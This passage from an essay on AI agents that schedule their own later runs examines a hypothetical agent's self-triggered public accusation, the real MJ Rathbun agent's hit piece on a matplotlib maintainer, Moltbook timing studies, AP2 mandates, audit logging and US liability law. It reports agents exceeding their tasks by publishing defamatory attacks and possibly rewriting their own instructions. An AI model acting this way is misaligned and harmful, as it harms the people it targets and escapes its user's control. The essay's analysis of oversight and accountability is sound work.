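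The kind of act matters even more. If a polite reminder has a 2% chance of causing a $20 loss, the expected loss is 40 cents, so even a perfect review isn't worth $1. If a public accusation has a 10% chance of causing a $20,000 loss, the expected loss is $2,000, and a reviewer who catches 5% of bad accusations saves $100 on average. The loss should include Acme's as well as Dana's, although Dana has less reason to count Acme's.

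So it makes little sense to confirm every run regardless of what it does. Dana would do better to skip confirmation for reminders and require it only for acts that could do serious damage, which would also keep the number of prompts low.

### Deciding in advance

Yan's study also tested rules that people set in advance. Before the simulated day began, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They then blocked only about 40% of the actions that exceeded the task. After statistical adjustment, this was about 20 percentage points lower than the rate for confirming every action.

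The main reason was that most of the rules only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they had to decide later, and then they usually said yes. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had explicitly approved 133. It isn't clear why these people approved more than those who had set no rules. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that the dangerous cases were already covered. They felt about as much in control as everyone else.

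This is evidence against a mandate made up mostly of "ask me" rules, but much weaker evidence against one with firm limits. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked every excessive action of that kind without blocking anything the task required, yet only 10 of the 35 chose it. The four categories were also very broad. Dana might hesitate to rule out all outgoing messages but would readily rule out public posts about customers.

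People may also pay more attention to a plan than to a single step. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people read plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) lists plan approval as one way to reduce fatigue. Another is to confine the agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can act without asking. This cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic figures cited in the paper.

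Some products already control scheduled work with limits set in advance. Glean, which makes AI software for workplaces, runs scheduled agents without confirming each run. Glean's *Security Best Practices for Scheduled Triggers Agents* instead has administrators choose which tools may make changes unattended. It advises fixed destinations and caps on how much one run can change, and warns against sending to "all email addresses in the thread". Certain changes to an agent's configuration also stop its schedule until each user reactivates it.

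A simple addition would be to notify the user when the agent schedules a run for itself. Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. A self-scheduled run already has a countdown, often lasting days. Dana would have had more control if the software had sent a notification with the new instruction, "Acme has ignored four reminders, escalate", when run 4 scheduled run 5.

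The software could also check the new instruction at that point. Anthropic does something similar when Claude hands part of a task to a second agent, called a subagent. The subagent receives Claude's instruction as if a user had written it, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic's classifier checks the instruction at the handover, while it is still recognisable as Claude's choice. Run 4's note to run 5 creates the same problem.

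### How AP2 turns consent into a mandate

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a detailed design for a bounded mandate. It lets an agent buy things while the user is away. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* for version 0.2 gives the example of someone who wants two concert tickets as soon as they become available, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. The purchase works as follows:

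1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants it to buy.
2. The user reviews the terms on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code rather than a language model, and approves them by authenticating, for example with a fingerprint.
3. The trusted surface creates a signed open mandate. This contains the conditions for the purchase and ties them to the agent's own cryptographic key, so that another program can't use them.
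4. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it signs a closed mandate for that specific order.
5. The seller and the company that supplies the payment details check the closed mandate against the conditions in the open one. They must use ordinary code for this too.
6. If the seller can't tell whether an order meets the user's needs, it can require the user to come back and confirm.

AP2's design assumes that nobody can reliably prevent attackers from manipulating an agent through the text it reads. It therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker and has other parties enforce the limits. The agent might still buy poor seats, but it can't spend $5,000 on them. The documentation also recommends keeping open mandates as short-lived as practical and notifying users even when the agent acts alone.

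Verifiable Intent, a related system that Mastercard developed with Google, provides evidence of what the user approved. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passwordless login, it combines the user's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines and communicates permission, while Verifiable Intent proves it. The Paypers reports that merchants can also use Verifiable Intent to judge whether an autonomous purchase needs further confirmation. Such a record can prove that Dana signed certain terms, but not that Dana read or understood them.

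A ticket purchase under AP2 does fairly well on the decision test. The user has decided what to buy, the maximum price and the conditions for buying, while the agent chooses when to buy and which seats. Such agents decide "if, when, and how" to transact, as Kaushik puts it, but within terms the user has approved.

### Dana's instruction as a mandate

AP2 handles payments, whereas Dana mostly wants emails sent. However, the protocol allows others to define new kinds of mandate and new conditions. If Dana typed "follow up as needed", an agent working this way might reply:

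> I'll email Acme's accounts department about this invoice up to four times in the next four weeks, at least three days apart. Before each email, I'll check that day's bank statement. I may also pay for up to two tracked letters to Acme, at no more than $10 each. If Acme replies, I'll stop and ask you what to do.

Dana could change these terms before signing. Some of them fit conditions that AP2 already has, while others would need new ones.

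| Term | How the mandate would express it | Already in AP2? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to two letters, whenever the agent thinks best | `payment.agent_recurrence`, with frequency `ON_DEMAND` and at most two occurrences | Yes |
| Only through Dana's usual postal service | `payment.allowed_payees` | Yes |
| At most $10 each and $20 in total | `payment.amount_range` and `payment.budget` | Yes |
| Nothing after four weeks | An expiry time | Yes |
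| Emails only to Acme's accounts department | A list of permitted recipients | No |
| Up to four emails, at least three days apart | A maximum number and a minimum gap | No |
| No email unless that day's bank statement shows the invoice is unpaid | A check against the bank's records | No |
| Stop when Acme replies | A condition that suspends the mandate | No |

The `ON_DEMAND` setting makes the letters agent-timed. The mandate doesn't need to forbid public accusations, because it permits only what it lists.

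Mandates would be harder to enforce for messages than for payments. A ticket seller has good reason to check a mandate, because it wants to be sure the sale will stand. A website that publishes complaints has no such reason and would accept the accusation without a mandate. Dana's own software would therefore have to block any message not covered by a mandate, using code the agent can't change. For instance, Dana could follow Glean's advice to use fixed destinations and give the agent an email tool that can reach only one address.

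### What Dana cannot write down in advance

Some of what Dana wants is hard to turn into a condition that software can check. The ticket buyer has this problem too. Software can compare a price with $1,000, but AP2 has no condition for "close to the main stage", so someone has to turn the phrase into a list of acceptable tickets. "Be polite" is even harder to turn into a condition. Dana could approve the exact wording of every email, but then the agent couldn't adapt it to what Acme says.

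AP2 sensibly requires the checking software to treat any condition it can't interpret as unmet. The software can then ask the user to approve the specific purchase. In Dana's case, a condition such as "only if it won't upset Acme" would mean asking Dana instead of letting the agent guess. If many conditions were like that, though, Dana would be back to confirming nearly every run.

Dana also can't list every change of circumstances in advance. Acme might offer to pay in instalments, or its accounts manager might reply from hospital. The rule that any reply stops the agent covers both cases, even if Dana foresaw neither. It doesn't cover news that reaches Dana some other way. If Dana hears from a friend that Acme is in trouble and decides to be lenient, the agent will keep sending reminders until Dana remembers to cancel the mandate.

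The hardest safeguard to write is one against a mistake that Dana doesn't know about. Dana would have thought to require a same-day bank statement only after suspecting that the files might be wrong. A mandate can't make up for that, but it can limit what the agent does with false information, so that Acme receives an unnecessary reminder instead of a public accusation.

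## Can anyone tell afterwards who started a run?

Suppose run 5 has published its accusation and Acme wants to know whether Dana ordered it. Acme can see the post, but not the timer, the note run 4 left or Dana's original message. Dana could say the agent acted alone, and Acme could not check. The target of the February 2026 attack by the agent MJ Rathbun was in the same position, and some basic facts are still unknown even though the agent's user has come forward.

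### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. Maintainers review code changes that others propose. AI tools had produced so many poor proposals that matplotlib's maintainers began to require a human behind each one who could show that they understood the change. Shambaugh tells the story in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series of four posts on The Shamblog.

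On GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers share their work, Shambaugh had described a small speed improvement and reserved it for beginners. Willison (2026), a blogger who covered the case at the time, also notes its label, "Good first issue". Shambaugh spent longer writing up the task than the change itself would have taken, because the point was to give newcomers practice. An account called crabby-rathbun, which used the name MJ Rathbun, submitted the change and reported that it cut the operation from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the request on the ground that the task was for human contributors. (The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile to be worth having from anyone.)

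Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a post on the agent's website, lists what the agent did next. It searched GitHub for Shambaugh's earlier work and found that he had made similar speed improvements himself. It then wrote and published a post accusing him of hypocrisy, and linked to it from the closed request. The first link was wrong, so the agent deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. According to Willison, the comment read, "Judge the code, not the coder." The post attacking Shambaugh was about 1,100 words long. It named him in its title, attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. By the agent's account, the episode took two hours.

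*Two Hours of War* ends with a list of next steps, including monitoring Shambaugh's response and perhaps appealing to other maintainers. An agent could easily turn such a list into timers for later runs, but outsiders can't tell whether this one did. The agent later published an apology, left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link to its post rather than his.

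### What the user said

The agent's user came forward anonymously six days after the attack, and The Shamblog published extracts from their statement. The user called the project a kind of social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran in OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine and had its own accounts. The user switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

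The main instruction was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The user also told the agent to create timers for checking mentions, finding projects and responding to issues. According to the statement, the agent was to set up "reminder/cron-style behaviors for almost everything" and manage them itself. It was also supposed to blog often, so the user could read about its work without receiving messages. If the statement is true, many of Rathbun's runs were self-scheduled at the user's request.

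The user's messages were short. When the agent reported a comment or a mention, the user usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The user says they did not order the attack or read it before it went online. Their statement also includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but this contradicts the denials on either side of it, so the user probably left out a "not". After the agent reported that people had reacted badly, the user told it to act more professionally.

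The user also shared the agent's "soul" file, a text that OpenClaw loads at the start of each session to set the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to hold strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, to champion free speech, and not to be obnoxious. The last line invited the agent to update the file. The user doesn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech appeared or changed, so the agent may have written some of its own instructions.

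Much of this account has no independent support:

| Point | What supports it |
| --- | --- |
| The account submitted code, Shambaugh refused it, and the account linked to an attack on him | Public GitHub pages, Shambaugh's posts and Willison's report |
| The account was active day and night for 59 hours, and published the attack about 8 hours in | GitHub data that Shambaugh collected and published |
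| A model wrote the attack | Its style, the speed of the work and the invented details |
| The person who came forward controlled the agent's website | They were able to publish on it |
| The agent set and managed its own timers, as instructed | The user's word |
| The user neither ordered the attack nor read it first | The user's word, and comments from the agent that corrective guidance came only afterwards |
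| The soul file read this way when the agent wrote the attack | The user's word, and a copy posted by the agent that lacks the last few lines |
| What woke the agent for the run that produced the attack | Nothing public |

The agent's comments and its copy of the soul file add little evidence, because a user who controlled the agent could have had it post anything. The agent's account was also inconsistent. In one comment, which The Shamblog quotes, it described guidance from its user but also indicated that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, says only that the agent "allegedly" published the attack.

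### Three explanations

Shambaugh gives his personal odds for three explanations, putting 75% on the agent having written and published the attack without the user ordering, reviewing or approving it. His evidence includes the agent's 59 hours of continuous activity and the speed at which the research and two posts of about 1,000 words appeared, which he considers too fast for a person. The agent also already had a blog and a working connection to GitHub. Its posts have the usual marks of AI writing, while the user's statement rambles and contains spelling mistakes. The user's apostrophes are curly, as if from a word processor, and the agent's are straight. Shambaugh also thinks a troll would have attacked more people and would not have had the agent apologise. The attack stayed online after the apology, which suggests to him that nobody was supervising the agent.

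This 75% covers a range between two possibilities. In one, the user wrote a combative soul file and then paid little attention. Mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest that a human wrote at least some of it. In the other, the agent gradually rewrote the file, as OpenClaw's default text invites it to do, and many lines read as if a model wrote them. Shambaugh thinks the truth probably lies between them.

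Shambaugh puts a 20% chance on the user having ordered the attack, or seen it coming and approved it. The user is anonymous, apologised half-heartedly and could have invented the whole statement. They could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours without it appearing in any public log. They might have wanted attention, or to make the agent look more autonomous than it was. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral, which suggests a possible profit motive, although Shambaugh suspects outsiders created it.

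The last 5% covers the possibility that no agent was involved and a person wrote the attack or generated it in an ordinary chat. Shambaugh allowed for this because nothing like the attack had happened before, and because he had read that people were behind much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Most of the evidence for the first explanation counts against the third but does little to distinguish the first from the second. A person could hardly have typed for 59 hours, but could have sent one message in the eighth hour, and the GitHub data would look the same. Style and speed do little to distinguish them either, since a model ordered to attack someone also writes quickly and in its usual style. The evidence that favours the first explanation over the second is mostly about the user's motives, such as the apology and the absence of further attacks. The ratio of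 75 to 20 is a reasonable guess, but a ratio much closer to even would be easy to defend.

Shambaugh himself thinks that the exact degree of autonomy hardly matters to the public, because personalised harassment is now cheap either way. For the people attacked, he is probably right. But it matters for who is liable, and even certainty about the first explanation would leave open how the run began. His explanations concern who decided on the attack, and at least three triggers fit the first one:

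- A timer that the agent had created to check for mentions went off, and it found the closed request.
- GitHub notified the agent, and the notification started a run.
- The agent told the user about the closure, and the user replied "you respond, dont ask me".

In the third case, a person's message started the run, so it would pass the immediate-trigger test. The user could still truthfully say that they had not ordered an attack. It is unclear from the statement whether there was such an exchange about the matplotlib request. If the agent was still working when Shambaugh closed the request, there may also have been no new run.

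### Looking for people in the timing

The figure that Shambaugh cites about Moltbook comes from *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), which examined 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents during the site's first fourteen days. Agents there had apparently founded a religion and called humanity obsolete, and Li wanted to know whether people had prompted them to do so.

The method relies on the heartbeat, a recurring wake-up in OpenClaw. Moltbook's instruction file sets a minimum of four hours between visits. At each heartbeat the agent reads the site, decides whether to post, and goes dormant again. But a person can tell an agent to post at any time. Li therefore took evenly spaced posts as a sign of the heartbeat and unevenly spaced ones as a sign of human prompting.

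To measure evenness, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an agent's posts:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps between posts typically lie from their mean. Suppose two agents each post five times in 16 hours, leaving four gaps with a mean of 4 hours.

- The first agent's gaps are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours. The squared differences from the mean are 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 0, which average 0.005. The square root is about 0.07 hours, and dividing by 4 gives about 0.02.
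- The second agent's gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 15.4 hours. The squared differences average about 43.3. The square root is about 6.6 hours, and dividing by 4 gives about 1.6.

Li would class the first agent as very regular and the second as irregular. The study covers only agents with at least five posts and excludes their comments, which are often replies to somebody else and so follow no schedule.

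| Coefficient of variation | Li's category | Agents | Share | Li's reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The other 82% of all agents remain unclassified. None of the six viral themes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account. The 54.8% figure counts accounts rather than activity, and a person who prompts a real agent isn't posing as one. Shambaugh therefore misreads the result in describing it as 54% of Moltbook activity coming from people posing as bots, but adds that the figure might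 reflect prompting.

### The shutdown as a check

Li had no list of posts known to be human-prompted, so could not test the method directly. Two other possible signs of human influence, the content of the posts and the profiles of the agents' owners, showed no significant link with timing. Li relied instead on an unplanned outage. After security researchers found Moltbook's database open to anyone, the site went offline for what Li gives as 44 hours. When it returned, every agent's login credentials had been cancelled, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

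Li expected agents with attentive owners to come back first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li treats this as the main confirmation that irregular timing reveals human influence.

This check is weaker than it looks. An owner who reconnects an agent quickly is paying attention, but isn't necessarily telling it what to post. Li also gives two incompatible explanations of the restart. For the first six hours, Li says that regular agents had to wait for their owners. For 3 to 6 February, when the share of autonomous agents reached 47.9%, up from 9.2% around the shutdown, Li says that regular agents needed no manual reconnection and so resumed before people did. Both numbers could be correct, since they cover different periods. But the restart was not much of a test if an early return by either group would have supported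 the method.

Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. In describing the method, Li says it ran from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is about 68 hours. If it began on 1 February, the date Li gives elsewhere, it would have lasted about 44 hours. Li did the study in under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

### Irregular timing without a human

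In *Autoreflection*, a philosophical study of Moltbook agents, Lewis (2026) argues that very regular posting can establish automation, but irregular posting is only evidence of a human author. An automated agent may post irregularly because a mention or an outside event triggered a run, because it retried after a site limited its requests, or because its owner's laptop shut down or the owner ran out of paid computation. It may also wake on schedule and decide not to post.

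A simple calculation shows how much the last of these reasons matters. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts at each wake-up with probability p, independently of what it did before. Over a long period, the coefficient of variation of its gaps approaches √(1 − p):

- If it posts at 90% of wake-ups: √0.1 ≈ 0.32
- If it posts at 75% of wake-ups: √0.25 = 0.50
- If it posts at 50% of wake-ups: √0.5 ≈ 0.71

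If an agent runs on a perfect timer and nobody prompts it, Li's method would therefore normally call it autonomous only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. An agent that posts less often would normally be classed as mixed. Skipping posts doesn't by itself push the long-run figure above 1, but chance could do so when there are only four or five gaps between posts.

The coefficient of variation for self-scheduled runs can be well above 1. Suppose an agent in one of Claude Code's self-paced loops posts a progress note every time it wakes. It waits 2, 2, 3 and 2 minutes while a build is running, then 60 and 60 minutes once nothing is pending. The mean gap is 21.5 minutes and the standard deviation is about 27 minutes, so the coefficient of variation is about 1.3. Li's method would class this agent as human-influenced, even though the model chose every interval.

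A heartbeat fires whether or not there is anything to do, but an agent that picks its own times waits briefly when things are happening and longer when they aren't, much as a person would. The method is therefore most likely to misclassify the agents that decide most for themselves. Nobody knows how many Moltbook agents picked their own times, so nobody can say how much too high the 54.8% figure is. The study doesn't rule out that people were behind the religion and the manifestos, but timing alone is poor evidence that they were.

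Regular timing may prove that a timer woke the agent, but it doesn't prove who set the timer, and Lewis's formula doesn't account for this. Someone who schedules a cryptocurrency advertisement every four hours produces the same pattern as an agent acting on its own, and Li mentions that people could imitate a heartbeat in this way. The agents that Li classed as autonomous also posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or about once every two hours, although Moltbook's instructions specify at least four hours between visits. Some may have posted more than once per visit, but others were probably on faster timers set by a person or a model.

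Elsewhere in the study, Li infers from the timing of comments that one human controlled four accounts, which produced about 32% of the comments in the initial period. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments typically came 12 seconds apart. Li may well be right, but the timing shows only that a script was running.

Lewis has a better way to detect machine writing, which is to look at how fast it is posted. One agent, eudaemon_0, posted two comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart, faster than any person could type. But the comments would have arrived just as quickly if a person had told the agent to answer every thread on the page, so their speed doesn't show who asked for them.

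### What a record would need to contain

Better statistics would not solve this problem, because the same public behaviour can follow from very different instructions. The answer has to come from records made when the trigger was created. For any run, they would need to answer five questions:

| Question | Dana's run 5 | The run that produced the attack on Shambaugh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What woke the agent? | A timer | Unknown |
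| Who created that trigger, and in which run? | The model, in run 4 | Unknown |
| What text did the run start from, and who wrote it? | "Acme has ignored four reminders, escalate", written by the model | Unknown, apart from a soul file of uncertain authorship |
| Which human instruction does the run go back to? | Dana's "follow up as needed" | By the user's account, to fix bugs, blog and manage its own timers |
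| Who saw the plan before the run, and when? | Nobody | Nobody, by the user's account |

With such records, an investigator could start from the accusation against Acme and trace run 5 to the timer, the timer to run 4, and so on back to Dana's message. This would establish what woke the agent each time and which human act came first. The stored texts would show which choices Dana had made and which the model had made. The entry for who saw the plan would show whether Dana had a chance to stop it.

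The program that runs the scheduler should write these entries, since a model's account of itself can be as muddled as Rathbun's. But the tool call alone doesn't show who chose the time, so each entry has to include the messages that led to the call. The record should also cover changes to standing instructions, as Rathbun's case shows. Before the user came forward, Shambaugh asked for the history of the soul file, which would have shown when each line appeared and, ideally, whether the user or the agent had added it.

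Current products keep only part of this information. Cloudflare's records of scheduled tasks don't show who wanted each task, and a stored prompt in Anthropic's cloud tasks doesn't show whether a person or the model wrote it.

### Proposals for better records

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) reports on a closed workshop of lawyers, technologists and former officials. Participants warned of a "traceability crisis", because today's logs are designed on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind each online action. Some proposed "responsibility anchors", identity markers and auditable histories that stay with an agent as it moves between systems. They did not agree on a format and doubted that the industry would settle on good practice soon. They also expected that investigators might come to rely on probabilistic attribution,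 which Li attempted, with the difficulties just described.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme, in which each agent has an identity made of four parts: a fingerprint of its model, a profile of its behaviour, a cryptographic key, and a delegation that ties its actions to a particular human for a limited time. The scheme is meant partly to counter owners who deny responsibility for what their agents did. Under such a scheme, Shambaugh would not have had to wait six days for somebody to come forward, provided that GitHub had been able to recognise unregistered agents and had refused them.

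A signed delegation shows who allowed an agent to act and until when, but not whether a particular run began with that person's message or with a timer the agent had set. If Dana had signed one for four weeks, the same signature would cover both run 1 and run 5. The scheme also ties an agent's identity to one model and treats an undeclared change of model as tampering. Rathbun's user changed models routinely, so they would have had to declare each change or look like an attacker.

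Other calls for traceability are less specific. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and their owners traceable, with platforms required to enforce them. Shkolnikov says safeguards for long-running agents must cover provenance and authority, among other things, but has not built or tested any.

None of these proposals settles who should keep the record. Rathbun's user controlled the machine, the accounts and the files, and could have edited any log before releasing it. A company that hosts agents is better placed to keep an honest log, but it may prefer to show that the user was responsible. The scheduler could send a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry to an outside service as soon as the entry is written. This would keep the contents private and make later changes detectable. It wouldn't help if the original entry was false, or if the user gave the order by a route that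 the software didn't log.

Even an accurate and complete log can leave room for dispute. Suppose Rathbun's log showed that the user typed "respond how you want", one of the short messages they say they often sent, a minute before the agent began to research Shambaugh. It would then be clear that a person's message started the run, but people could still disagree about whether that person started the attack.

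## How does the law divide liability for harm between user and developer?

A log can show which choices Dana made and which the model made, but Acme also needs a legal rule that makes someone liable. Acme's most obvious claim is defamation, because run 5 made a false and damaging statement about a business public. In the United States, a private claimant generally has to prove that the defendant published the statement and was at least negligent about whether it was true. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, counts a statement as published if someone communicates it to a third person "intentionally or by a negligent act". Dana never meant to tell anyone about Acme, so the claim against Dana depends largely on whether Dana was careless.

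No court seems to have decided a case like this one. California has come closest to having rules for one, with a statute on AI and liability and a growing number of suits against AI developers, so we will assume that Dana and Acme are both there.

### Was Dana careless?

California holds people responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill", according to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025). Under that standard, Acme could point to an instruction that didn't limit how the agent did the task, a payment filed in the wrong place, and Dana's failure to check what the agent was doing.

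Many American courts judge precautions with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

Suppose an open-ended instruction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a false accusation that costs Acme $20,000. The expected harm is $20. Typing "email only" takes a few seconds, so Dana should have typed it.

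Holding Dana liable is difficult because Dana must have been able to foresee the risk. A small business owner who has only seen an agent send polite emails could reasonably say they never expected it to attack someone publicly. That argument has become weaker since February 2026, when the MJ Rathbun attack showed that an agent could do this. It would be weaker still for a company that runs agents on hundreds of invoices and employs people to supervise them.

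Self-scheduling can help either side of this claim. If Dana knew that the agent would keep starting new runs for weeks, a reasonable person in Dana's position would have checked on it occasionally, and every reminder was another chance to do so. Dana had no reason to check if the product never disclosed that it could set its own timers. If the agent had published the accusation within minutes of Dana's message, neither point would arise, and Acme would have to rely mainly on the wording of the instruction and the misfiled payment.

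Leaving an agent running can count against its user. In *Capconvert v. Brown*, a company sued a former employee over trade secrets and obtained a temporary order against using its information or AI tools built with it. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge in California found in July 2026 that the defendants had violated the order by continuing to operate AI agents that they had developed with the company's information or that still had access to it. The judge also rejected the former employee's attempt to treat his own affirmative conduct as a separate matter. Dana was under no such order, so the ruling doesn't establish how often an ordinary user must check on an agent. But it would make it harder for Dana to argue that sending one message and then doing nothing can't be a fault.

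Dana also has duties after the post goes up. Under the Restatement, people who know that defamatory material is displayed on property they control, and who unreasonably leave it there, can be liable for its continued publication. A court could easily apply this rule to a post on Dana's account. Liability would then depend on how long Dana left the post up, not on who started run 5.

### Could Dana be liable without being careless?

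Employers are liable for harm their employees wrongfully cause at work, even if the employers took every care. Baker McKenzie includes this rule, called vicarious liability, among the principles that point toward holding people and companies responsible for their AI agents.

The rule does not always apply when employees depart from their task. In *Joel v Morison*, an English case of 1834, a cart knocked down a pedestrian. The judge told the jury that the driver's master was liable if the driver had merely taken a detour while on his master's business, but not if he was on "a frolic of his own". An employee who breaks the employer's rules isn't necessarily on a frolic. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver obstructed a rival's bus although his employer had expressly forbidden it. The company still had to pay, because he was trying to win passengers for it.

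Run 5 looks much more like the bus driver's manoeuvre than a frolic. The agent had no actual authority to publish the accusation, but doing so served Dana's purpose of getting an invoice paid. Dana would probably be liable if the agent were an employee. The result might be different if a rude reply from Acme had led the agent to publish gossip about Acme's buyer, because that would not have helped to get the invoice paid.

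It makes little difference who plans an employee's day. A sales representative who decides on Monday to visit a customer on Thursday is still at work during the visit. But a person who controls when and how they work looks more like an independent contractor than an employee, and a client usually isn't liable for a contractor's wrongs. The more Dana's agent plans for itself, the more it resembles a debt-collection firm rather than a member of Dana's staff. By that analogy, greater autonomy would reduce Dana's liability, which seems a poor result unless the developer takes on the liability a contractor would bear.

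A more basic problem with the analogy is that vicarious liability makes one person liable for another person's wrong, while American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent. On that view, there is no employee whose wrong Dana could be liable for. The developer could also be the employer in this analogy, since it trained the model and may run it on its own servers.

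English judges faced a similar choice in *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946). A harbour authority had hired out a crane and its driver, who injured a man while working for the hirer. The hirer had told the driver which cargo to move, but the authority had trained him and the hirer couldn't tell him how to work the controls. The House of Lords held the authority liable. Dana likewise chose the job but had little say in how the model did it, so if a court applied employment law to AI agents, it might well treat the developer as the employer. Until a court applies it, ordinary negligence is the safer basis for a claim against Dana.

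### A defect in the product

A product can be defective because of its design or because it lacks an adequate warning. Claimants usually argue both defects under strict liability, which doesn't require proof that the maker was careless, and under negligence, which does. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a wrongful-death suit filed in San Francisco, makes all four claims. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court had already coordinated twelve other cases in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused psychological harm by reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts.

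Self-scheduling matters most in a claim about design, because the developer decided how it would work. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) make the general point in *Designing Loyalty* that how far an agent acts without its user is a design choice, which the developer, the deploying company or the user may make. Under California's risk-benefit test, once a claimant shows that a design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A court would look at whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and how much less useful the agent would have been.

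Acme could offer several alternatives, some of them already on sale:

| Alternative design | Would it have stopped run 5? | What Dana would lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A scheduled run cannot create another, as in Hermes by default | Yes, if the opening run had set only one timer | Runs 2 to 4 as well, unless the opening run scheduled them all |
| The software prints each delay and the reason for it, as in Claude Code | Only if Dana read it and saw the danger | Almost nothing |
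| The agent needs approval before it publishes anything | Yes, unless Dana approved the post | A few seconds, on rare occasions |

The third argument is Acme's best. It concerns only what a self-scheduled run may do, so the agent could still choose the days for its reminders. A developer could answer that some customers buy agents specifically to have them post online unattended, but it could offer those customers a setting that allows this.

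In a failure-to-warn claim, Acme would argue that nobody told Dana the agent might change its methods between runs. Acme would have to show that a warning would have changed what Dana did, which isn't obvious given how little people read warnings. Even a good warning doesn't generally excuse a design the developer could reasonably have made safer.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had embezzled money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned its user that it could make mistakes and the user had quickly worked out that the claim was untrue. Acme has a stronger case than the radio host did, because the people who read run 5's post never saw a disclaimer and the agent addressed the accusation to them rather than to Dana.

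Acme would still face two obstacles. The first is that an AI agent may not count as a product, and strict liability generally doesn't extend to services or to the ideas in a text. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides from George Mason University, presents *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide, as a turning point on this question. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the product claims proceed where they concerned the design of the chatbot app rather than the ideas it expressed. A complaint about hidden timers or missing approvals concerns design, so it fits that ruling better than a complaint that the model wrote something nasty.

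The other obstacle is the type of loss. Strict product liability covers personal injury and property damage but usually not lost orders or a damaged reputation, which are what Acme has suffered. So Acme would probably have to prove negligence or defamation against the developer too.

A pending case may show how far a third party can get with such claims. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), a woman is suing OpenAI because her former boyfriend allegedly used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. Like Acme, she is complaining about what somebody else's AI system wrote. But OpenAI can point to the man's decision to send the reports, whereas in run 5 the model's output reached the public without anyone deciding to send it.

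Genasci Smith and colleagues want developers and deployers to owe users a duty of loyalty, especially in areas like finance and health. This would address agents that steer users toward the developer's own products. It would do little for Acme, because the duty is owed to the user, and in run 5 the agent harmed Acme while trying to serve Dana.

### The new European rules

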